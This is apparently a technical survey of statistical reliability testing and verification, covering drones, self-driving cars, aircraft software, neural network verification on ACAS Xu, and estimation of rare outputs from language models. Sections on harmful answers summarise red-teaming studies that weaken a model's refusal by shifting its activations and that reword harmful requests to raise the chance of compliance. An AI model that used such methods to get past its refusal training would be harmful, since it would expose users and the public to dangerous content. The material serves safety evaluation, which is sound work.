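Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting a good drone and β the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one, both 5%. The engineer rejects the drone if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.053. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, as in *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011).

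Suppose the drone fails on flight 120 and passes all the others:

| Flights so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0.34 | Continue |
| 120 (failure) | 3.4 | Continue |
| 300 | 0.67 | Continue |
| 581 | 0.053 | Accept |

A second failure on flight 180 would have raised the ratio to about 20, and the engineer would have rejected the drone. With no failures, the engineer would have accepted it after 326 flights. A zero-failure plan needs 299 flights to support a failure probability below 0.01, but a drone with p = 0.001 would fail it about a quarter of the time. The sequential test takes at least 27 more flights to accept a drone, but a drone with p = 0.001 would fail it only about 5% of the time. A fixed plan with the same two error limits needs 628 flights and allows two failures.

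The engineer can check the ratio repeatedly and still limit the chance of wrongly rejecting the drone. If p really is 0.001, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however many runs the engineer makes. A ratio with that property has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19, so the chance of a wrong rejection is at most 5.3%. This is slightly above 5% because the test uses Wald's simplified limits. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with error targets of 20% and 10%, where the error rates were guaranteed not to exceed 22.2% and 12.5% but were only 17.5% and 8.2% in 10,000 simulated tests.

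If p lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the test may return either verdict, and neither counts as an error. An acceptance therefore supports the claim that p is below 0.01, not that it is below 0.001. An assessor should check which of the two numbers the safety case quotes. Moving the two numbers closer together makes the verdict more precise but requires more runs.

### Starting from a prior belief

The 95% describes how often the procedure is right. None of these methods gives a probability that the drone is good enough. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior distribution describing what engineers believe about p before testing. With a Beta(a, b) prior, k failures in n runs give a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior for p.

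If the prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean runs the probability that p is below x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. It takes 2,994 clean runs to reach a 95% probability that p is below 0.001, one fewer than before. With Jeffreys's prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, it takes about 1,920.

The prior can matter much more than that. Suppose engineers give an even chance that the drone cannot fail at all, and otherwise treat all values of p as equally likely. After n clean flights, the probability that it cannot fail is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 99 flights make them 99% sure. Yet the drone that fails in a 1-in-10,000 gust would also complete 99 clean flights about 99% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the prior gave almost no probability to small, nonzero values of p. A Bayesian figure in a safety case is therefore no more credible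 than the evidence for its prior, and an assessor should check how much the figure changes under a less favourable prior.

### Choices that have no probability

Random sampling requires a probability for everything that can vary, but some choices have none. An attacker picks whichever action does the most harm, and a computer's scheduler may run two tasks in either order by rules the engineers do not know. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking does not work for models that mix such choices with random events.

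D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools accept models that leave some choices open, and make those choices uniformly at random. Suppose a system fails only if an attacker makes the right one of two choices ten times in a row. Uniform sampling gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,024, but an attacker who knows the sequence succeeds every time. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 1 in 1,024 figure. Reachability tools avoid this problem because their bounds cover every permitted choice.

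The failure probability is well defined once a strategy fixes the choice in every state. D'Argenio and colleagues sample strategies as well as runs, and represent each strategy as a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with several options, the software hashes the strategy number together with the state and uses the result to pick an option. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, without the software storing a table of choices.

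The software then estimates the results of each strategy from separate runs. If it tried 100 strategies with a 95% interval for each, there could be a 99.4% chance that at least one interval was wrong, so it divides the permitted error among the strategies. Cutting the error for each strategy from 5% to 0.05% only raises the number of clean runs needed from about 3,000 to 7,600. The software also tests the most promising strategies again with fresh runs, because their first results were probably due in part to luck.

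Strategy sampling gives a lower bound on the harm the worst strategy can cause, but no upper bound, because the sample may miss worse strategies. It can therefore show that an attacker is dangerous, but not that every attacker is harmless. In the attacker example, about 1 strategy in 1,024 makes all ten choices correctly, so by the rule of three, a sample needs about 3,070 strategies to have a 95% chance of including one. If the attack needs 40 correct choices, the proportion falls to about one in a trillion.

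D'Argenio and colleagues tried their method on 40 problems in which a strategy has to balance several goals, such as reward and effort. They sampled fewer than 10,000 strategies per experiment and, where they could, compared the results with the true optimum. They report the factor by which the sampled results would have to improve to match the optimum, so a factor of 1 is a perfect match.

| Problem | States | Exhaustive method | Sampling | Factor |
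|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, two goals | 2,560 | 1 s | 1.5 to 13 s | 1.01 to 1.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6 to 13 s | 7.3 to 18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | Over 1 hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 43.5 to 117 |

Sampling was fast on all three problems, but on the largest it missed the optimum by a wide margin. If an engineer used the method to look for the worst attacker, a similar gap would make the system seem far safer than it is.

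### Building driving scenarios from parts

Testing a system in a new setting normally requires new runs. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) try to reuse old runs in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They simulate a car with a neural network controller on four road pieces: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They then calculate how the car would perform on routes that join these pieces, without simulating the routes.

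One of the specifications forbids the car from nearly stopping more than once. Suppose the car has no near-stops on the straight road in 80% of runs, one in 15%, and more than one in 5%. Suppose it then has at most one near-stop at the intersection in 95% of runs, and none in 70%. The car meets the specification with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.865.

This calculation assumes that the car enters the intersection in the same way whether or not it has just driven along the straight road, but it may arrive faster or at a different angle. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to intersection runs whose starting states resemble the states in which cars leave the straight road. The correction fails if few runs start in such states, and Pomalapally and colleagues assume that enough do.

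They tested seven routes against four specifications, with 1,000 runs per road piece, and compared the results with 1,000 direct simulations of each route. Across the 28 combinations, the two estimates of the probability of meeting the specification differed by 0.039 on average and by 0.116 at most. Chance explains part of the difference, since an estimate near 0.5 from 1,000 runs has a margin of error of about 0.03.

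However, the direction of the differences is a concern, because overestimating the probability of passing can let unsafe systems pass. For the five routes that join the pieces in a fixed order, each checked against two safety specifications, the calculated probability of passing was higher than the directly simulated one in nine of ten cases. In the worst of these, the calculated failure rate was 38%, against 46% in direct simulation. The ten cases reuse the same runs, so they are not independent evidence of a bias.

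In a second experiment, with 15 minutes of simulation, the method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, because the pieces are short and can be simulated in parallel. Its estimates settled faster, with a mean deviation of 0.029 against 0.039. Pomalapally and colleagues measured each deviation from the same method's earlier estimate, so a constant bias would not appear. When both methods had the same total computing time, their mean deviations were almost equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The saving therefore comes from using one set of runs for many routes. The method suits developers who need quick feedback, but an assessor would still want direct simulations of the routes that matter most. All the failure rates in the experiment were 2% or more, so the results do not show how well the method would estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000.

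### Text-generating networks

A network that generates text assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software often picks one at random. The same input can therefore produce an acceptable output on one run and a violation on the next. Engineers could estimate the probability of a violation by sampling outputs and counting failures, but since the network supplies the token probabilities, software can also calculate that probability directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) does this by building a tree of possible outputs.

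The tree follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. The software cuts off the other branches and records their total probability. If the completed branches that satisfy a requirement have a total probability of 0.90 and the cut branches have 0.06, the true probability of satisfying it lies between 0.90 and 0.96. This interval is certain for that input and has no confidence level, because the software does no sampling.

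Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small GPT-2 network that plans how to manufacture a part. Trained on 15% of the data, the network gave the correct plan for every test part when it always chose the most likely token. The tree's completed plans had a total probability of only 90.7% on average. The other 9.3% lay in cut branches, which could contain good or bad plans. Testing only the most likely output gives no information about these branches, which a system that samples tokens will sometimes follow.

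One requirement was that shaping steps come before finishing steps. The table shows the share of test parts for which the method could guarantee a correct order with a probability of at least 90%.

| Share of data used for training | Correct under most-likely-token test | Parts with guaranteed 90% | Average probability in cut branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 25.2% | 15.5% |
| 15% | 100% | 57.6% | 9.3% |
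| 30% | 100% | 97.1% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

Three of these networks have the same test score but very different guarantees. None of the four had a wrongly ordered plan among its completed branches, but the cut branches could still contain one. For the network trained on 70% of the data, the guaranteed upper limit on wrongly ordered plans is therefore 2.6% on average. If engineers instead sampled 3,000 plans for randomly chosen parts and found none in the wrong order, they could claim with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of plans are wrongly ordered. Following less likely tokens tightens the guaranteed limit only slowly. In a sample of 200 parts, lowering the threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the cut probability from 2.5% to 1.9%.

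The second system was a network with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas. Its vocabulary is about 50 times as large, and building the tree for each of 200 prompts took eight minutes on average, even though Spieker and colleagues capped it at 20 tokens. For 110 prompts, no completed branch was a chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, about two thirds of the probability of completed formulas was on invalid ones. Much longer outputs would produce far larger trees, whereas the number of sampled runs needed for a given limit does not depend on output length.

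## Failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling

Three thousand clean runs support a failure probability below about 1 in 1,000, but some systems have far stricter targets. Civil transport aircraft usually have to stay below one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this target would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. They don't consider the target excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems. Supporting this target at 95% confidence would take 3 billion clean hours by the zero-failure bound.

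Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by starting from the failure-free time already observed. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore only 50%.

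Engineers have tried to get around this by repairing each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply the idea to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its first six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

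Running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. If two programs each failed independently on one input in 100,000, both would fail on one in 10 billion. In experiments, however, programs written by different teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Fast simulation has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but point out that the doubt is then about the simulator and the software that judges each output. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability that testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that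 engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### How many miles a car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a developer needs

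ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would take less than seven weeks, but a developer with that many cars on public roads is no longer testing before deployment.

A car with a tenth of the human death rate would still have about a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing this test. Measuring the death rate, rather than only bounding it, requires observing many deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show, at the same confidence, that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

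The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. With k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a standard error of 10% takes 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, getting that many by ordinary sampling takes about 100 million runs. A 95% margin of error of 10% would take 384 million runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in real operation.

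1. Engineers choose a second distribution, q, in which failures are more common.
2. They draw n runs from q.
3. They give each failing run a weight of p(x)/q(x), and each passing run a weight of 0.
4. They add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose again that the hangar drone meets a dangerous gust once in 10,000 flights and always hits the beams when it does. In 1,000 ordinary simulations, the gust would probably never occur. If the engineers instead simulate the gust in half of the flights, about 500 flights fail, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate.

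Suppose the altimeter also freezes on one flight in 2,000, whatever the wind, and that this too sends the drone into the beams. The true failure probability is then about 0.0006. The engineers do not know about the fault, so they have not made it more common in the simulations. About 78% of the time, none of the gust-free flights among their 1,000 simulations includes a freeze. In that case, the estimate is still 0.0001, a sixth of the true value, and the standard error is still about 3%, so nothing in the output suggests a problem.

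The method is still unbiased. A gust-free flight that included a freeze would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate by 0.002, and over many repetitions these rare increases bring the average estimate up to the true failure probability. But an engineer who runs the analysis once will probably see none of them. Plain sampling would have been less misleading here, because a thousand plain flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below 0.3%, which is true of this drone.

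### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more likely events. To exceed 10 m, a drone must first exceed 9.2 m, then 9.5 m, and so on. If each stage has a probability of about 1 in 10, software can estimate each one from a modest number of runs and multiply the results.

Suppose the drone's peak altitude now rises gradually with the strength of the winds.

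1. The software simulates 1,000 flights with winds from the operating distribution and finds the altitude that the highest 100 exceed, say 9.2 m.
2. It discards the other 900 flights and copies the remaining ones until there are 1,000 again.
3. It changes the winds in each copy slightly, many times over. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps likely winds more common than unlikely ones, and it rejects any change that brings the peak below 9.2 m.
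4. The copies now resemble a fresh sample of flights that exceed 9.2 m. The software finds the altitude that the highest 100 of these exceed, and repeats the process until it reaches 10 m.

| Altitude | Flights above it | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m | 100 of 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 9.5 m | 100 of 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 9.7 m | 100 of 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 9.9 m | 100 of 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 m | 240 of 1,000 | 0.000024 |

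With 20 changes per copy, the four rounds of copying bring the total to 81,000 simulations. If the changes make the copies practically independent, the standard error is about 20%. Plain sampling would need about a million flights for the same precision. For a failure ten times as rare, splitting needs one more round of 20,000 simulations, while plain sampling needs ten times as many flights.

Splitting can also miss the frozen altimeter. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 flights includes a freeze, and small changes to the winds cannot introduce one. In that case, the software follows the strong winds up to 10 m and reports 0.000024, about a twentieth of the true value. A flight with a working altimeter and light winds is far from the beams by this measure, even though one fault would send it there. Repeating the analysis from new starting flights helps, since five repetitions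 would all miss the freeze only about 8% of the time. Part-X, which estimates the violating share from a statistical model, made a similar error. It reported upper bounds of zero for requirements even though other tools had found violations of them.

### Rare outputs of neural networks

Webb and colleagues (2019) first used splitting on neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, which applied it to image classifiers. Webb and colleagues' software altered the input image in small random steps, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026). Text is harder to alter gradually because replacing one word can change the output completely.

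Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random input. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of producing random input text. To measure the true probabilities, they first ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each type of text, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

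Two of the four methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. QLD splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can therefore give an estimate above zero without finding any input that produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

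Importance sampling did best, QLD came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. But importance sampling often returned zero because its search found no suitable input. Wu and Hilton replaced these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer wouldn't have for a new network.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without that adjustment, so the zeros counted against importance sampling. They also added a splitting method that alters activations instead of text. Its levels are the margins by which the chosen token's score trails the highest other score. The results depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of error:

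- QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. It did better than splitting when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty.
- Splitting had less bias. It did better on two of the three networks, and about equally well on the third, when both errors carried similar penalties.

The splitting method also made some severe underestimates, especially on random hexadecimal text. Parulekar and Liu trace these to the distribution they fitted to the activations, which did not match the real distribution at its extremes. Some of the altered activations may also not correspond to any possible text. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence, "not certified bounds". Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

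An event's probability can be easy to calculate even when it is infeasible to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to calculate if we treat the codes as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this kind of calculation for networks with random weights. Its method tracks an approximate distribution of activations through the layers instead of sampling inputs, and its advantage over plain sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. Trained networks have much more structure, so the result does not directly apply to them.

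### Harmful answers from language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. The table compares one answer to each request, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request.

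| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with fewer answers. They make an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from a mixture of the unsafe and original versions, have another model judge whether each answer is harmful, and weight the harmful ones by how likely the original model was to write them. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

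That comparison covers only the less rare failures, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain answers and left out requests for which none was harmful. They also report much smaller probabilities, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which 10,000 answers cannot confirm. Such an estimate could be far too low if the original model has a way of giving harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely uses.

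The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the harmful meaning but using no tricks to get an answer. For one request to Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the requests users actually send.

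### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst query will be among far more queries than a developer can test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests a pattern for the largest of these probabilities. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

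−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. On the same pattern, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answer can therefore still warn of a query that succeeds one time in ten.

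Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries. They then forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and the total risk over as many as 500,000. Most of their tests concern instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a single curve to all the tested queries. An error of 1 in the table means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

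| Forecast | Mean error, extreme value method | Mean error, single curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tested queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For the first of these, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the single curve.

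To save computing time, most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts in that experiment had a mean error of only 0.17, and 75% of them were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

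Angell and colleagues followed up this work by replacing the probability of a fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues had attempted, and both sets contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

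Neither study tested what happens when users start sending a different kind of query. The forecast assumes that the worst queries in deployment continue the trend of the worst ones in testing. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, and no tested query contains anything like it, the ten highest probabilities will not reflect that misbehavior.

### Adding a belief that the system has no faults

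Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results show. They may have proved parts of it correct, or built it by a method that has worked well before. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) therefore expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments, and they look for claims that are conservative given what an expert believes.

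An expert's belief on its own supports only a weak claim about a system's reliability. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, and says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the first run could be just over 1 in 100. A few runs without failure would rule out that the system always fails, so it helps to combine the belief with operating experience.

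Conservative Bayesian inference does this with a single stated belief: the probability θ that the system has no faults and so can never fail. Engineers don't have to describe the remaining 1 − θ in any detail. The calculation assigns it to whichever failure probability q makes the result worst. After n clean runs, the chance that the next run fails is then

(1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

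The worst value of q is close to 1/n, because a system with a much larger q would probably have failed already, and one with a much smaller q is unlikely to fail on the next run. The first row of the table uses Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no knowledge. The other rows give guaranteed limits for a large n.

| Belief that there are no faults | Chance of n more clean runs | Chance that the next run fails |
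|---|---|---|
| None stated | 50% | 1/n |
| 50% | At least 83% | At most 1/(3.6n) |
| 90% | At least 97% | At most 1/(25n) |
| 99% | At least 99.7% | At most 1/(270n) |

The gain is largest over a long service life. The observer with no prior knowledge would give the system about a 1% chance of running without failure for 100 times as long as the test. An observer who is 90% confident that the system has no faults would give it at least a 90% chance over any period, because a fault-free system never fails.

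The method also avoids the overconfidence of the earlier Bayesian example, in which 99 clean flights raised confidence that the drone could not fail from 50% to 99%. With the conservative method, that confidence may stay at about 50%.

Aircraft targets are still difficult to meet. To show that the chance of failure in the next hour is at most one in a billion, engineers who are 99% sure beforehand that the system has no faults need about 3.7 million hours of testing without a failure, which would take more than four years with 100 copies running continuously. With only 10,000 failure-free hours, they would have to be about 99.997% sure beforehand.

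A belief that strong needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n past projects. If engineers knew nothing about the method beforehand, they should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Eight fault-free systems would justify a 90% belief and 98 would justify 99%, provided the new project resembles the old ones. In their 2011 article, they complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turns out to be false, although such figures would be direct evidence for θ.

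The calculation also assumes that the clean runs are independent and come from the operating distribution, and that someone would have noticed any failure. For neural networks, the main difficulty is justifying the belief. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely, so an assessor could hardly accept a 90% belief that a large network has no faults. A belief that the network meets one narrow specification, backed by a proof, would be easier to defend.

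## Proof and sampling applied to the same network

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 small neural networks, which the verifiers' competition also uses, have become a standard test case for verification tools. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It reads five numbers about the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Property 2, which applies to 36 of the networks, requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

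Verifiers can now quickly decide whether an ACAS Xu network ever breaks a property, but finding out how often it does is much harder. The networks are small enough for software to prove bounds on the violation rate and fast enough to sample in large numbers, so researchers can check each kind of evidence against the other. Most of the studies count every permitted input equally, so their violation rate, like Part-X's estimate, is a share of the possible inputs and may differ from the failure probability.

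### Exact Count and RoMA

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe an algorithm called Exact Count. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any violation, and then whether it contains any safe input. If the region is entirely safe or entirely violating, the algorithm records its size. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Finally, it adds up the sizes of the violating regions. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

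RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates the same share by sampling, and needs no access to the network's weights:

1. It draws thousands of random inputs from the permitted region, or around a chosen input, and runs the network on each.
2. For each run it records the highest score among the wrong answers.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and tests again.
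4. It calculates from the fitted curve how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a threshold.

Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would exceed it 0.13% of the time. RoMA can therefore estimate a failure probability even if no sampled input failed.

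Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with their own version of Exact Count on seven small test networks and five ACAS Xu networks. The table gives violation rates for the test networks.

| Inputs to the network | Exact Count | Time | RoMA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 13 min | 20.76% | 8 min |
| 2 | 55.44% | 6 min | 54.44% | 8 min |
| 2 | 68.20% | 4 min | 67.94% | 8 min |
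| 5 | 10.60% | 44 min | 9.64% | 8 min |
| 5 | 50.33% | 62 min | 50.48% | 8 min |
| 5 | 95.35% | 59 min | 95.41% | 7 min |
| 10 | None after 24 h | 24 h | 77.22% | 8 min |

RoMA's estimate was within one percentage point of the exact violation rate in all six cases where Exact Count finished, though it was too low in four of them. Levy and colleagues say RoMA takes minutes instead of hours, but Exact Count was faster on two of the two-input networks, and its longest completed run took about an hour. On the five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes and Exact Count had not finished any after 24 hours, so the study has no exact figures against which to check RoMA there.

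### From one per cent to one in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose RoMA as the basis for a legal certificate. They conclude from RoMA's agreement with Exact Count that sampling can provide the assurance safety-critical systems need. Their example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours of operation.

Agreement to within one percentage point does not support a claim about a rate of one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller. A program that always reported a violation rate of zero would also be within one point on every network whose true rate is below 1%.

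The lowest rate for which Levy and colleagues had an exact figure was 10.60%. At rates like these, RoMA's bell curve is hardly necessary, because counting the failures among about 9,700 random inputs gives an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Another of their experiments suggests the same. They tested two versions of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, changing single letters to imitate typing errors. The scores did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation, yet RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% correct were close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by trying every possible change. If the estimates are accurate even when the curve doesn't fit, their accuracy is little evidence that the curve is right.

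At a probability of one in a billion, the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 10,000 normally distributed scores is usually less than four above it. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the curve, which RoMA has to extend into a range where it has no data. Suppose one input in 100,000 triggers some unusual behaviour in the network and always causes a failure. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing all of these. The remaining scores may fit a bell curve perfectly, and RoMA could give an estimate of one in a billion when the true figure is 10,000 times as high.

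Even if the bell curve is exactly right, the estimate is sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation typically comes out about 2% too high or too low, which changes a one-in-a-billion estimate by a factor of about two.

The exact figures are also too imprecise for such a test. Marzari and colleagues had already run Exact Count on the three two-input networks and got 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. These differ from the later "exact" results by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, perhaps because the two versions divide the inputs differently.

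Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples a certificate would need. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the answer is about 2.6 billion billion images, which would take 84,000 years to test at a million images per second. That sample size would account only for sampling error from differences between images, because the calculation assumes that RoMA's score for each image is correct.

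### Guaranteed bounds on a failure probability

Software can also prove limits on the failure probability without counting every violation. It divides the inputs into regions and tries to prove that each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Suppose the regions proved safe have a total probability of 97%, those proved unsafe 1%, and the undecided ones 2%. The failure probability is 1% if all the undecided inputs are safe and 3% if they all cause failures, so the true value must lie between these limits, with no confidence level involved.

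Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with limits of 0 and 100%. Their software repeatedly picks the undecided regions with the highest probability and bounds the network's outputs on them with CROWN, a linear relaxation method. If the bounds show that a region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the software adds the region's probability to the matching total. Otherwise it splits the region. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits are correct at every step, apart from computer rounding errors, so an engineer can stop the software at any time.

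They tested the method on property 2. For three networks, an earlier tool called ProVe_SLR had calculated the exact violation rate.

| ACAS Xu network | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, in 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0 to 3.31% | 0 to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, in 12 h 21 min |
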